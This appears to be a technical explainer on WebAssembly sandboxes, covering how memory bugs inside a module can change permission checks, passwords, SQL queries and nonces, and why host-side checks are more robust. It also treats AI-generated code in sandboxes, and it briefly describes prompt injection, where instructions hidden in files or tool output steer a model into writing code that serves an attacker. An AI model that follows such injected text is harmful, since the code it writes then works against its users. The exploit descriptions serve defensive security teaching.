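# WebAssembly sandboxes, memory bugs inside the module, and permission checks in AI-generated code

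## How a WebAssembly sandbox separates a module from its host

WebAssembly (Wasm) is a low-level binary format for programs. Developers write in C, C++, Rust, Go or another language, and a compiler turns the source into WebAssembly. The same file can then run in a browser, on a server or inside a larger application, regardless of the processor. WebAssembly was announced in 2015, and by 2017 every major browser could run it. Figma and Google Earth use it on their websites. It has since spread to cloud services, small devices and plugin systems, in large part because of its sandbox, which prevents a program from accessing anything on the machine except what the software running it provides.

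An agent, meaning a language model that acts through software tools, may launch package installers, test runners and newly written snippets dozens of times a minute, according to *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining AI-generated code on Linux. Nobody reviews code at that rate, so some designers of agent systems run it in a WebAssembly sandbox. The sandbox protects the host machine but does much less to protect the data inside the program, some of which may determine who is allowed to do what.

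### Modules, hosts and imports

A compiled WebAssembly program is a *module*, which other software loads and runs. The program that loads it is the *host*, such as a browser, a web server or an agent framework. The host uses a *runtime*, software such as Wasmtime, to check the module, compile it to machine code and execute it. Before any of the module's code runs, the runtime verifies that every instruction gets operands of the right type and that every branch and direct call has a valid target. It rejects any module that fails.

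A module on its own can only compute. WebAssembly has instructions for arithmetic, branching, calling functions, and reading and writing the module's own memory, but none for opening a file or sending a network packet. Under W3C's *WebAssembly Core Specification* (2024), a module can act outside itself only by calling an *import*, a function that the host supplies. If the host supplies only a function that prints text, the module can only compute and print text.

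The standard lets the host choose a module's imports, and a careless choice can undo most of the sandbox's value. *Everything Old is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, 2020) notes that a web page can give its module any function available to JavaScript, including `eval`, which runs arbitrary JavaScript code.

Outside the browser, many hosts use WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, a ready-made set of imports for files, clocks, networking and the like. The project's own document, *Security*, describes a system based on *capabilities*, in which a module starts with no access and the host grants each permission separately. In the oldest version of WASI, the host opens certain directories before the module starts and passes in numbered handles for them. The module can read through a handle it holds, but it can't request one for a directory the host left out.

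### What the runtime guards and what it leaves to the program

A module keeps much of its data in *linear memory*, a contiguous array of bytes whose addresses start at 0 and which grows in steps of 65,536 bytes. Whenever the module reads or writes this memory, the runtime ensures that the address lies within the memory's current size. Wasmtime's *Security* explains that Wasmtime by default relies on the processor's page faults to catch bad accesses. An access past the end causes a *trap*, which stops execution at once and gives the host an error, while an access anywhere before the end succeeds.

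Lehmann and colleagues divide a module's data into managed and unmanaged. The runtime keeps managed data in its own storage. This data includes return addresses (the record of where execution resumes when a function ends), local variables, WebAssembly's global variables and the intermediate results of calculations. Instructions refer to these by number, as in "read local 0". No instruction yields the address of local 0, so a stray pointer cannot reach it. While running, a module also cannot read or rewrite its compiled code.

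Unmanaged data is everything in linear memory. A WebAssembly local variable holds a single number (newer versions of the standard add short vectors and opaque references), so compilers put strings, arrays and records in linear memory. The heap, from which a program requests memory as it runs, is there too. So is the heap allocator's bookkeeping, because the allocator is ordinary code inside the module. A C programmer may also take the address of a variable, for example to let another function fill it in. Managed data has no address, so the compiler puts any such variable in linear memory, even if it is one number or a yes-or-no flag.

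A C program compiled to WebAssembly has two stacks. The runtime's call stack holds return addresses and simple local variables, and the other stack lies in linear memory. *Security Risks of Porting C Programs to WebAssembly* (Stiévenart, De Roover and Ghafari, 2022) describes how the C compiler Clang manages this second stack. A global variable holds the address of the current top of the stack. A function that needs 64 bytes for its arrays subtracts 64 from that variable on entry and restores it on exit. The runtime executes these steps as ordinary arithmetic and memory writes, and nothing marks the 64 bytes as belonging to that function.

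In the textbook attack on a native program, the attacker writes past the end of a buffer and overwrites the return address to redirect execution. WebAssembly prevents this by keeping return addresses outside linear memory. But *WADE* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in running modules, notes that the data a program uses to make decisions often sits in linear memory with its other data, all of it permanently writable.

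A WebAssembly module was limited to one linear memory for years, but version 3.0 of the standard lets it declare several. Rossberg (2025), the specification's editor, announced the version in September of that year and named the separation of private data as one use for multiple memories. Each write instruction specifies its memory in advance, so an overflow in one memory cannot continue into another. This separation guards only against accidents, because code inside the module can still write to every memory the module declares. An existing C program also gains nothing from several memories until someone restructures it to use them. Version 3.0 also adds storage that the runtime manages by garbage collection, which compilers for Java, Kotlin and similar languages use.

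### Memory safety and the two security questions

A *buffer overflow* happens when a program writes more data to a buffer, a block of memory set aside for some purpose, than the buffer can hold, and the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory. A *use-after-free* happens when a program returns a piece of memory to its allocator but later uses an old pointer to it. By then, the allocator may have given the same memory to another part of the program, so the old pointer leads to unrelated data. MITRE's *CWE-416*, the entry for this bug in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists modified data, leaked data and crashes among the consequences. If a program that checks permissions reads a user's role through the old pointer, it might instead read a comment that a visitor typed.

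Both bugs can occur in WebAssembly, even though people often describe it as memory-safe. According to WebAssembly's *Soundness*, the part of the specification that sets out what the type system ensures, a program reads and writes only the locations that it defines: its locals, its globals, the entries of its tables and any location within a linear memory. The blog post *In What Sense is WebAssembly Memory Safe?* (2023) describes memory as the language's only data structure, and that structure as safe. A C compiler lays out a name buffer and a role inside that memory, so the guarantee doesn't protect one from the other.

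Lehmann and colleagues distinguish host security, which concerns whether a module can harm its host, from binary security, which concerns whether an attacker can turn a bug in an honest module against that module, its data and its users. WebAssembly's designers gave host security more weight. In *Security*, the project lists protecting users from buggy or malicious modules as its first goal, and promises to help developers write safe programs only within the constraints of that goal. According to the same page, a write to one object in linear memory can overwrite adjacent objects, because the bounds check applies to the region as a whole.

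The design protects the host well. A module can normally reach beyond its own memory and imports, which is called a *sandbox escape*, only through a fault in the runtime or the host. The isolation therefore depends on the runtime being implemented correctly, as the developer post *security and correctness in wasmtime* (2022) acknowledges. Julia's security advisory *JLSEC-2026-1361* records a recent case in which a module could reach host memory if the host ran Wasmtime with a non-default compiler. A module can also do damage without escaping, by calling a powerful import that the host has allowed it to use.

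*In-module corruption* occurs when a memory bug changes the module's own data and the effects stay inside its linear memory. Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* counts any memory error in the host as a vulnerability. It does not count cases where Wasmtime computes a wrong value that leads the module to corrupt its own heap, so long as the effects remain in the sandbox. This seems reasonable for a runtime, but it means that the runtime does not protect a role stored in the module's memory from such corruption.

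### A long name and a one-byte role

A hypothetical C module manages notes for a team. It stores the logged-in user's display name in a 16-byte buffer at addresses 1024 to 1039 and their role in the byte at address 1040, where `m` means ordinary member and `a` means administrator. The module's linear memory has 65,536 bytes, so valid addresses run from 0 to 65,535. The host provides an import called `delete_note`. Only administrators may delete notes, so the module calls `delete_note` only if the byte at address 1040 is `a`.

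A member logs in, and the module writes `m` to address 1040. The member then changes the display name to "Bartholomew Giovanni". The name has 20 characters, counting the space, but the programmer forgot to compare the length with 16. The copying loop puts the first 16 characters in the buffer and the remaining four (`a`, `n`, `n`, `i`) at addresses 1040 to 1043, so the role byte changes from `m` to `a`.

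The runtime allows all twenty writes because it requires only that each address be below 65,536, and the highest is 1043. A name starting at address 1024 would have to be at least 64,513 bytes long to cause a trap, and a loop that copies one byte at a time would have changed the role about 64,000 bytes earlier. Bartholomew's long name changed the role by accident, but an attacker who knew the layout would choose the seventeenth character to set the role.

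When the member next presses "delete", the module reads the role byte, finds an `a` and calls `delete_note`. The permission check runs as the programmer wrote it, its code and the runtime's call stack are intact, and every branch goes where the compiler intended. *WALMA* (Draissi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which anyone who can change the variables behind a decision can subvert a program without diverting a branch. The system it presents looks for corruption in snapshots of linear memory, but it cannot detect a change as small as one flag or one byte.

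The effect of the overflow depends on small details of the program. If the role had been a local variable whose address the program never took, the overflow could not have reached it. But a local variable lasts only as long as its function runs, and this role has to last from the login to the deletion. If the module had rewritten the role after each name change, it would have erased the damage before anyone noticed.

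The host can make the decision instead, using its own table of accounts, which it keeps outside the module's memory. It started this module for a session that the table lists as a member's. When the module calls `delete_note`, host code looks up the session in the table, finds "member" and returns an error.

| Display name | Byte at 1040 | Module's decision | Role in the host's table | Host's decision |
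|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bytes or fewer | `m` | refuse | member | refuse |
| "Bartholomew Giovanni" (20 bytes) | `a` | allow | member | refuse |

The check on address 1040 is a *module-side check*, a permission check whose code runs, or whose data lies, inside the module. The lookup in the table is a *host-side check*, which the host makes on data that the module cannot write. Running the comparison in host code isn't enough if the host reads the role from address 1040 or accepts it as an argument of `delete_note`, because an overflow that changes the role still produces the wrong answer. If the host relies on the module for the current user's number, an overflow that reaches that number does as much harm as one that reaches the role. Wasmtime's advice to host authors is to validate every value that comes out of a module before doing anything unsafe with it, even if they wrote the module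 themselves.

Host-side checks have limits too. The host can refuse actions a member isn't permitted to take, but it can't tell whether the member intended a permitted one. If members could delete their own notes, a corrupted module could still delete the wrong one of a member's notes. Likewise, if a host passes in WASI handles for two directories, a bug that changes a stored handle number can send a file to the wrong one, but not to a third directory. Corrupted output can also cause harm outside the module. *An Analysis of Modern Web Security Vulnerabilities Inside WebAssembly Applications* (Corrias, Pisu and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks whose effects stay within the module from attacks that work because the surrounding web application processes the corrupted output.

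### Honest code, hostile code and shared modules

How much a memory bug matters depends on who wrote the code in the module and on what else the module contains.

The programmer of the notes module intended the role check to work, and an attacker can only supply input, such as a name. The only problem is the missing length comparison. Once the programmer adds it, this input can no longer change the role, and the module-side check works unless the module has another such bug.

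An attacker who wrote the notes module doesn't need a bug to get past the role check. They can leave the check out, or write an `a` to address 1040 with an ordinary instruction. Removing every overflow from the module would not help, because the attacker controls the code that was supposed to stop them. Only the host's choice of imports and the host's own checks restrict such a module.

A WebAssembly sandbox doesn't separate trusted rules from untrusted scripts when both are in the same module. Interpreters make it easy to combine them by accident. Python, for instance, can run in WebAssembly through an interpreter compiled to a module, which reads each script as data. A developer might load a company's access rules into that module and run other people's scripts beside them, with everything in one linear memory. A script's author doesn't choose the module's instructions, so an attack on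 the rules has to use either a memory bug in the interpreter or the access that the scripting language gives one piece of code to another's data. Python gives quite a lot of this access.

Agent skills are reusable packages of instructions or code that an agent loads for a task. *SoK* (2026), a survey of them, treats the scope of the sandbox as the key design question: one for each skill, one for the whole session, or an arrangement that varies with trust. If a session-wide sandbox is a single module, a memory bug in one skill can affect every other skill's data.

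AI-generated code can fall into any of these three situations, and the person who runs it may not know which. The honest-but-buggy case is the familiar one. For example, someone asks a model for a plugin that reads a file format, the model writes it in C and omits a length check, and a stranger later supplies a malformed file.

Generated code can be hostile even when neither the user nor the model is malicious. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a file, a web page or the output of a tool, and the model follows them. Any program the model then writes may serve the attacker. *Sandlock* assumes that a confined process may run code influenced by an attacker or take in data controlled by one. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), a design for financial agents, goes further and treats all code from an agent as a hostile payload that may run only inside WebAssembly. That is probably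 the right default, because a host that withstands hostile code also withstands buggy code. But it means the host can't rely on a permission check inside the generated code, however carefully the model wrote it.

When a host runs model-written scripts in an interpreter that also holds the permission rules, the scripts and the rules share a module. An agent framework that keeps one long-lived Python module per user could end up with this arrangement without anyone choosing it.

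*Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes a system in which models write their tools in Rust, and every action a tool takes passes through a single import where the host can check it. Safe Rust guards against accidental errors by preventing most overflows and use-after-free bugs. If a hijacked model deliberately writes a harmful program, the protection comes from the host's checks at the import.

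The host can also keep sensitive data out of the module altogether. *Turn* (2026) presents an agent programming language that connects to model providers through WebAssembly drivers with no imports. A driver returns a description of a web request with a placeholder for the credential, and the host fills in the credential and sends the request. Because the credential is never in the driver's linear memory, neither an overflow in the driver nor a driver written by an attacker can leak it from there. But the driver writes the URL, so the host still has to decide which addresses may receive a request with a real credential.

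## Three attacks and 26 programs: the 2020 study of memory bugs in WebAssembly

Haas, Rossberg and colleagues (2017), engineers from the major browser makers, presented WebAssembly to other researchers in *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly*. To explain why a browser can run an untrusted module in the same process as its other code, they wrote that a buggy or exploited program could at worst "make a mess of the data in its own memory". Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel asked how much harm an attacker can do by corrupting that data.

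Lehmann and colleagues presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2020. They assumed a non-malicious module with a memory bug and an attacker who can only supply its input. Denis (2018), in *WebAssembly doesn’t make unsafe languages safe (yet)*, had already compared the inside of a module to MS-DOS, an operating system that let any program write almost anywhere in memory. Two industry white papers from the same year described example attacks. The 2020 study added complete attacks on three platforms and the first measurements of how exposed real modules are.

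### Protections that modules lacked

Compilers and operating systems add protections to native C programs, which run directly on the processor, to limit what a memory bug can do. Lehmann and colleagues found that WebAssembly lacked most of these protections.

An operating system leaves many addresses between areas of a native program's memory unmapped, with no memory behind them, and a write to one of these ends the program. Linear memory has no such gaps, so an overflow on the stack can run on into the heap. Endless recursion does similar damage. On most native systems the growing stack hits an unmapped "guard page" and the program crashes, but in a module the stack in linear memory grows over whatever comes next.

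Modern native programs keep fixed data, such as file names written in the source code, in memory that the operating system marks read-only. WebAssembly can't make any part of linear memory read-only. If a C programmer declares a string `const`, the compiler rejects code that directly assigns to it, but a stray write at run time can still change it. Lehmann and colleagues thought this was perhaps their most surprising finding.

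Address space layout randomisation moves a native program's stack, heap and code to different places on each run, so an attacker usually has to discover an address before using it. A WebAssembly module's data has the same layout in every run, so an attacker can study a copy of the module to learn where its data lies when others run it. Randomising the layout would help only a little, because 32-bit addresses probably leave too few possible positions for strong protection.

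A stack canary is a value that the compiler places beyond a function's buffers. Just before the function returns, the program checks the value and stops if an overflow has changed it. The compilers in the study added no canaries to modules, so a program with an overflow usually kept running with the altered data. That data could belong to the function with the bug or to any function that had called it.

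The heap was also vulnerable because some small allocators lacked checks that larger ones make on their own bookkeeping. Compilers offer small allocators because browsers download a module just before running it, so developers want small files. Two allocators without these checks were emmalloc, which comes with Emscripten, a widely used compiler from C and C++ to WebAssembly, and wee_alloc, an option for Rust programmers. An overflow that altered the bookkeeping could let an attacker make the allocator write a chosen value to a chosen address. A bug that initially reached only a few neighbouring bytes could then change almost anything in linear memory.

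The memory a bug can reach depends partly on how the compiler arranges three areas: the stack, the heap, and the static data, which holds fixed strings and global arrays. The heap always comes last, so that it can grow. A buffer overflow on the stack runs towards higher addresses, while a *stack overflow*, in which the stack outgrows its area, runs in whichever direction the stack grows.

| Order in memory, from address 0 | Used in 2020 by | Buffer overflow on the stack can reach | Stack overflow writes over |
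|---|---|---|---|
| static data, stack (growing up), heap | Emscripten's older code generator | heap | heap |
| static data, stack (growing down), heap | Emscripten and Clang by default | callers' data, heap | static data |
| stack (growing down), static data, heap | Rust, and Clang with an option | callers' data, static data, heap | nothing, because the runtime traps |

### What WebAssembly still prevented

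Several classic attacks failed in every arrangement. Overflows could not reach return addresses. An attacker also could not write machine code into a buffer and run it, because no WebAssembly instruction can jump into linear memory.

Indirect calls were the weak point. In an indirect call, the program chooses which function to call while it is running, through a function pointer in C or a virtual method in C++. In a WebAssembly module, a function pointer is an index into a table of functions, and the program often keeps that index in linear memory. An overflow that changes the index changes which function the program calls.

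WebAssembly lets an attacker redirect the call only to a function in the table, so the attacker can't jump into the middle of a function. The runtime also checks that the function's type matches the type the calling instruction expects. But in 2020 WebAssembly had only four types, all of them numbers, and compilers turned both C integers and C pointers into the same 32-bit integer type. The check therefore couldn't distinguish a function that takes a customer number from one that takes the address of a command. WebAssembly's security page acknowledges that attackers can reuse a module's functions this way.

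The overflow in the previous section's notes module changed the role that the permission check read. A redirected call could instead leave the role unchanged and skip the module-side check by going straight to a function that the programmer meant to run only after the check.

### The three demonstrations

Lehmann and colleagues built a small vulnerable application for each of three hosts and attacked it.

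The browser application belonged to an imaginary image-sharing service. It converted users' pictures with a module that contained libpng 1.6.35, a version of the image library with a known buffer overflow. The application encoded each converted picture as plain letters and digits so that it could not contain markup, put it into HTML, and passed the HTML to the browser function `document.write`. A malicious picture overflowed a buffer on the stack, and the overflow continued into the heap and replaced the HTML with a script, which the browser ran as part of the page.

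Canaries stop this bug in a native program that a modern compiler builds with standard settings. In WebAssembly, the attack worked in both Firefox and Chrome. It could also spread between users if the service stored the malicious picture and others opened it. Denis had expected little trouble in browsers, reasoning that a page could leak only its own secrets, but a picture from one user could expose another user's secrets.

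The second application ran on Node.js, a server-side JavaScript runtime. It recorded whether customers were happy or unhappy, and chose between two logging functions through a function pointer. The program did not check a length that the client sent, so it copied too much data into a block on the heap. The overflow corrupted emmalloc's bookkeeping and, through it, the stored function index. As a result, the program called a function that ran operating-system commands, and the server executed a command that the client had chosen. The runtime's type check allowed the call because this function and the two logging functions all took one 32-bit integer and returned nothing.

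On Wasmtime, the researchers used a program that appended a fixed sentence to a fixed file. The program also had a stack buffer overflow in code unrelated to the file. By overflowing the buffer into the static data, they changed the file name the program used, the sentence it wrote and the opening mode, from appending to overwriting. The same C program compiled natively would have kept all three strings in read-only memory.

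None of these attacks escaped the sandbox. Each used an ability the host had already given the module, which was to add HTML to the page, run commands, or write files. Lehmann and colleagues note that the attacks depended on the available imports, and they advise developers to import only the functions a module needs. For example, the redirected call in the Node.js application could not have run a command if the module had not imported a function for running commands.

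The advice is harder to apply when the module needs the access for its ordinary work, as the file-writing program did. Lehmann and colleagues call the result an arbitrary file write, but WASI's rules limit it to files within the directories that the host opened. A host could narrow this further by offering only one import, which adds a line to one log file. The file's name and opening mode would then lie outside linear memory, so an overflow could change only the text of the line. Likewise, the browser application could have passed the picture's bytes to host code that built the HTML.

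These attacks show that such exploits are possible, but not how common they are. The researchers wrote the three applications to put a suitable bug near the data each attack needed, and only the libpng bug came from existing software.

### What the 26 programs contained

Lehmann and colleagues analysed 26 compiled programs, without running them, to judge how often real modules could be attacked in similar ways. Nine came from deployed software, including Figma, Adobe's PDF viewer, the 1Password browser extension, a port of the game Doom 3 and several image converters. The other 17 were C and C++ programs from SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of benchmarks, which the researchers compiled themselves. Together the 26 programs had 98,924 functions and 19.2 million instructions.

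The analysis looked for the instructions that reserve space on the unprotected stack in linear memory. It found them in 32,651 functions, one third of the total. Of these, 13,620 reserved 16 bytes, the smallest amount. Only 6% of all functions reserved 128 bytes or more, and one reserved a mebibyte.

A running program has many functions open at once, each waiting for the one it called to finish. Lehmann and colleagues estimated a 98.2% chance that at least one of ten nested functions has data on the unprotected stack. If each has a 33% chance, the chance that none does is 0.67 to the tenth power, or about 1.8%.

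The calculation assumes that each of the ten functions is a random draw from the whole collection. Real call chains aren't random. A parser may call itself ten times, and a chain of small arithmetic functions may use no stack memory at all. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact share, though, since the same calculation would give 89% if only one function in five had data in stack memory. A bigger limitation is that the figure is the chance that an overflow has any data to overwrite, even 16 bytes that an attacker would have no reason to change. It doesn't measure whether that data decides a permission.

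The study measured indirect calls, the kind of call that the attack on Node.js redirected. Almost one call instruction in ten was indirect, and the share ranged from 0.6% in an image-scaling module to 31.3% in Doom 3. For 48.1% of functions, the program contained at least one indirect call of the matching type that read its index directly from linear memory. An attacker who could already write anywhere in linear memory could redirect such a call to any of these functions.

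That percentage depends heavily on one program. Blender, a 3D graphics package, contributed about a quarter of all the functions and more than a third of the reachable ones. In the nine deployed modules, by the study's counts, 12,114 of 39,013 functions were reachable, or 31%, and the share ranged from 8% in an image encoder to 54% in Doom 3. An attacker also can't choose freely among the reachable functions at any single call, because the type check limits each call to one group of them. The groups averaged 33 functions, although Blender's largest had more than 5,300.

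The study's sample of 26 programs is small. Lehmann later collected WasmBench, a large set of real binaries, for the dissertation *Program analysis of WebAssembly binaries*.

Native compilers have a comparable defence called *control-flow integrity*, which restricts each indirect call to a set of plausible targets. The study compared WebAssembly's type check with three such systems: MCFI, πCFI and the one in the LLVM compiler. The table gives the size of the largest group of functions that each system treats as interchangeable. A smaller group leaves an attacker fewer choices.

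| Program | MCFI | πCFI | LLVM-CFI | WebAssembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| perlbench | 348 | 347 | 350 | 93 |
| mcf | 29 | 15 | no figure | 28 |
| namd | 187 | 113 | 30 | 12 |
| povray | 187 | 113 | 81 | 57 |
| omnetpp | 275 | 253 | 170 | 1,631 |
| xalancbmk | 1,141 | 608 | 95 | 3,893 |

On this measure, WebAssembly did best on three of the six programs and far worse than the others on omnetpp and xalancbmk. Both are C++ programs with many virtual methods. A native compiler can use the class hierarchy in the source code to distinguish between methods, but a WebAssembly module no longer contains that information. The native figures come from an earlier survey that used older versions of the benchmarks, so only the large differences are meaningful.

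Developers could already close much of this gap by turning on a compiler option in Clang. The option adds a finer check, based on C and C++ types, to the module, with a small overhead for each indirect call.

### The dispute over "at worst"

The designers' sentence is literally true of all three demonstrations, because the attacker changed only bytes in the module's own memory. But those bytes held HTML, a function index and a file name, which the module then used in dealing with its host. The sentence says only that the corruption stays inside the module, and readers could easily take it to mean that the harm does too.

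WebAssembly's security page goes further and concludes that modules don't need stack protection such as canaries, because the protected call stack and the limits on control flow already prevent an attacker from injecting code. They do prevent code injection, but a canary also detects an overflow that changes only data, which would have mattered in the libpng attack. The page still says stack protection is unnecessary, although it also warns about overwritten objects.

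An engineer on Firefox's WebAssembly engine replied to the study in the wingolog blog post *on "binary security of webassembly"* (2020). The engineer was sceptical at first, because a C++ program that runs natively can usually access everything its user can, including private keys and email, whereas the same program compiled to WebAssembly can access only what the host provides. The engineer accepted the study's findings but disagreed mainly about the remedy, arguing that protections such as canaries don't help programs that are already memory-safe and can't make unsafe programs behave as written. The engineer advised against shipping memory-unsafe programs, or at least against giving them access to `eval`.

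The post also concedes that the extra protections have some value, since running C and C++ was a main purpose of WebAssembly from the start and buggy programs will ship. I think this settles the practical question, but not the argument about design.

The post gives the example of a module that can ask a photo site to delete a picture and can also crawl web pages for pictures. A crawled page shouldn't be able to trick the module into deleting anything, but the engineer warns that the sandbox won't prevent this if the C++ code has a memory bug. The host has given both abilities to one module, so only the module's own code keeps them apart. If the host ran the crawler as a separate module without the deletion import, a bug in the crawler could not delete a photo by itself.

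### Compiler defaults in 2026

Some of the defaults the study examined have since changed. The linker, which joins compiled pieces into a finished module, decides the order of the areas in linear memory. According to LLVM's *lld 22.1.0 Release Notes*, the linker Clang uses now places the stack first by default.

The developer whitequark had requested this in the bug report *`--stack-first` should be the default for wasm-ld*, arguing that WebAssembly combined a very small default stack with no canaries by default, no checks for stack overflow and no memory protection. Whitequark wrote that only the simplest microcontrollers were as vulnerable in that respect. Rust and Zig already put the stack first.

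With the new order, runaway recursion hits the bottom of memory and causes a trap instead of overwriting static data. But static data, such as a fixed string that names a file or a permitted user, is now more exposed to buffer overflows on the stack. It lies directly above the stack, so an overflow reaches it before the heap. The file-writing attack on Wasmtime needed this layout.

As of mid-2026, Emscripten's source code explicitly sets the order of the stack and static data for the linker, so LLVM's new default doesn't carry over automatically. Emscripten's developers describe their own default as in transition. Clegg (2021), in *Reducing the default stack size in emscripten*, attributes the hesitation to download size, since static data at low addresses allows shorter instructions. Emscripten began to put the stack first in debug builds in late 2022. Since version 4.0.20, from November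 2025, developers have been able to override its choice with a linker option.

The thread that Clegg started also led Emscripten to cut its default stack from 5 megabytes to 64 kilobytes in version 3.1.27, in November 2022. Developers who tried their programs on the new default reported few problems, but a smaller stack is easier to overflow. According to Emscripten's settings file, a program that exceeds its stack fails silently unless the developer has switched on run-time assertions, which are off by default in optimised builds. A developer may therefore see a clear error while testing and ship a version that gives none.

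The same file makes dlmalloc the default allocator and recommends it to anyone who wants its security checks, which detect corrupted bookkeeping. Emmalloc, the allocator in the Node.js demonstration, still lacks these checks, but the file generally recommends it for programs that don't allocate very many small objects, because it is smaller.

*Securing Stack Smashing Protection in WebAssembly Applications* (2024) reports that canaries have become available in WebAssembly since the study, but whitequark's complaint was that compilers don't add them by default. *Defending Buffer Overflows in WebAssembly* (2026) presents a tool that adds canaries and a randomised layout to finished modules.

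Linear memory still has no standard way to mark a region read-only or leave a gap in it. A proposal for such controls was at the first phase of standardisation when whitequark wrote, and WebAssembly's security page lists page protection as a future possibility. Lehmann and colleagues suggested that a compiler could instead put constants in a second linear memory and never emit an instruction that writes to it. Version 3.0 of the standard allows multiple memories, but a C function may receive a pointer to a constant in one call and a pointer to the heap in the next. Each load instruction is tied to one memory, so the compiler would have to produce two versions of the function or copy the data between memories before each call.

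## Password checks and database queries changed from inside the module

The attacks that Lehmann and colleagues demonstrated in 2020 changed a web page, a function index and a file name, none of which controlled permissions. *How bad is a buffer overflow in an Emscripten-compiled application*, a 2017 blog post, describes an overflow that does change a permission check. A message too long for its buffer overwrites a yes-or-no variable called `isAdmin`, much as the long name does in the first section's notes module. The post is about C++ compiled to JavaScript, but those programs kept their data in one large array, as WebAssembly modules do.

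In the post's second example, a program leaks a secret without any change to memory. The program keeps a buffer for its responses in front of a session token, the secret string that identifies a logged-in user. C marks the end of a piece of text with a zero byte. If a response fills the buffer completely, there is no room for that byte, so the program reads past the buffer and sends the token along with the response. Whoever receives the token can present it to the host and pass a host-side check, because the token is genuine and the host's records are intact. A host can prevent this only by keeping the token out of the module.

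According to the post, how much a memory bug matters also depends on where the module's data comes from. A player who wants to cheat in an online game can alter the program running in their own browser, so a memory bug gives them little. The bug matters more when a website or browser extension processes data from someone else.

### A password that the visitor can replace

In *Bringing Binary Exploitation at Port 80*, Massidda, Pisu and colleagues (2024) wrote small C programs with deliberate bugs, compiled them with Emscripten and attacked them in the browser and on a server. One program compares what the visitor types with a password stored in linear memory. The comparison is correct, but a line that prints the visitor's text has a bug.

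C's standard printing function, `printf`, takes a template and a list of values, and replaces each placeholder in the template with a value. A *format-string bug* occurs when a program passes a user's text as the template. If the text contains placeholders, `printf` uses whatever is in memory where the missing values should be. Most placeholders only print what is there, but one makes `printf` write a number to an address in memory. Programmers can prevent this by passing the text as a value instead.

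Massidda and colleagues used the bug to replace the stored password with a single letter, then submitted that letter, which the program accepted. The fixed layout of linear memory made the attack easier. They say they were the first to show that a format-string bug can let an attacker read and write arbitrary parts of a module's memory.

The browser version of the attack is weak evidence of a real loss, because the visitor already has a copy of the module and could read the password out of the file. On a server, the visitor normally has no copy, so replacing the password would give them access they didn't already have. The attack is also harder there, because `printf` sends its output to the server's console, where the attacker can't see it. The researchers suggest that an attacker would have to find the password's location by repeated guessing.

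The server version also needed a newer release of Emscripten, which placed the password much further from the start of memory, probably because it put the stack ahead of the static data. Emscripten adopted that order for debug builds in late 2022. The greater distance meant the attack needed a much longer input, which might not fit in a small buffer, but the researchers describe a way around that limit.

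If one running copy of the module served many visitors, the replacement would last until the host restarted that copy. Until then, the real password would not work, which is perhaps the most likely way for anyone to notice.

A second program has a use-after-free bug. At startup, it allocates a block of memory for a record whose last few bytes hold the password, and it keeps a pointer to that record. The password check follows the pointer and compares the visitor's text with whatever is stored there. But the program can free the block and still run the check afterwards. If the allocator has by then reused the block for text from the visitor, the check compares two pieces of text that both came from the visitor.

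In this second case, the visitor's text goes into a block that the allocator properly assigned to it. The only mistake is that the password check still uses the old address. A stack canary would not detect this, because no write runs past the end of a buffer and overwrites the canary.

### Why a correct check gives a wrong answer

The module's function allows access exactly when the password a visitor types matches the bytes currently stored as the correct password. The owner wants it to allow access exactly when the visitor types the password the owner chose. These rules agree as long as the stored bytes match the owner's password, and the function does nothing to ensure that they do.

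A three-line password check is reliable only if no memory bug anywhere in the module overwrites the bytes it uses. Such a bug could be in an image decoder or text parser that has nothing to do with passwords. A programmer could test the check on every possible pair of strings, or prove it correct, and find no fault, because the bug is in other code.

Many websites store a *hash* of a password, a scrambled form that can't easily be turned back into the original. Hashing helps if an attacker can read the module's memory, but much less if they can write to it, because they can replace the hash with one made from a password they know, and the program will accept that password.

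The module could instead ask the host for the correct password just before each comparison. This would shorten the time in which a stray write could matter, but the fresh copy would still sit in linear memory, and the host would still depend on the module to report the result. A more robust design passes *p* to the host through an import. The host compares it with its own copy of *s₀* and records the login in its own table. An overflow could still change *p*, but the attacker would gain only another guess. A bug that reads memory could still expose a password that another visitor has just typed.

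### Database queries that the programmer never wrote

Corrias and colleagues, whose 2026 paper shares an author with the password study, looked beyond single checks to the defences that web developers commonly use, including one for databases. Programs send requests to a database in a language called SQL. If a program pastes a user's text straight into a request, the text can contain SQL that changes what the request does, which is called *SQL injection*.

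The usual remedy is a *parametrised query*, also called a prepared statement. The programmer writes the query with a placeholder for the user's input, which the program sends separately. The database parses the query before it uses the input, so the input can't change what the query means. In the notes module, the query might be "select the notes whose owner is ?", where ? stands for the user's number.

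This remedy depends on the database receiving the query that the programmer wrote. In a module, though, the query is a string in writable memory. Corrias and colleagues used memory bugs to replace the query before the program ran it. The database then correctly treated the user's text as a value, but in a query that the attacker had written. In the notes module, a replacement query might leave out the owner condition and return everybody's notes.

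Corrias and colleagues conclude that prepared statements still help but are not enough if an attacker can alter the query. A host can prevent this by keeping the query in its own code. The module would call an import such as `find_notes` with the user's text, and the host would supply the SQL and the user's identity. A memory bug could still change the text that the module passes, but it could not remove the condition that limits the query to that user's notes.

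If the query has to stay in the module, the database can limit the damage through its own permissions, for instance by giving the module an account that can read only certain tables. That works only when the database is outside the module. SQLite, a widely used database engine, can run as a WebAssembly module. If a program and its database share one linear memory, a bug may be able to change the stored records without any query.

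### Corrupted output and a search that leaks

In another test application, the module supplied a *nonce*, a random value that a program uses once, for example to mark the scripts that a web page may run. The web server inserted the nonce into a page through a template engine, software that builds pages by filling in a template and carrying out any instructions the template contains.

The module had a use-after-free bug. It freed the nonce's memory but kept the old pointer, and the allocator reused that memory for text from the user. When the server next needed the nonce, the module returned the user's text. The server put the text into the template as a valid nonce, and the template engine executed the instructions in it. The attack affected the server's own software without a sandbox escape, because the module returned the string through the normal route and the server trusted it.

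The server could have rejected any value that did not have the form of a nonce, say 32 hexadecimal digits. This would have stopped the template instructions, but not a well-formed value that the attacker had chosen in advance, and a predictable nonce is useless for security. The server could avoid both problems by generating the nonce itself, since a module has no special advantage in producing random numbers. Such unchecked use of data is common. *Wemby's Web* reports that 29,411 of 37,797 domains fully trust data from sources that an attacker might control.

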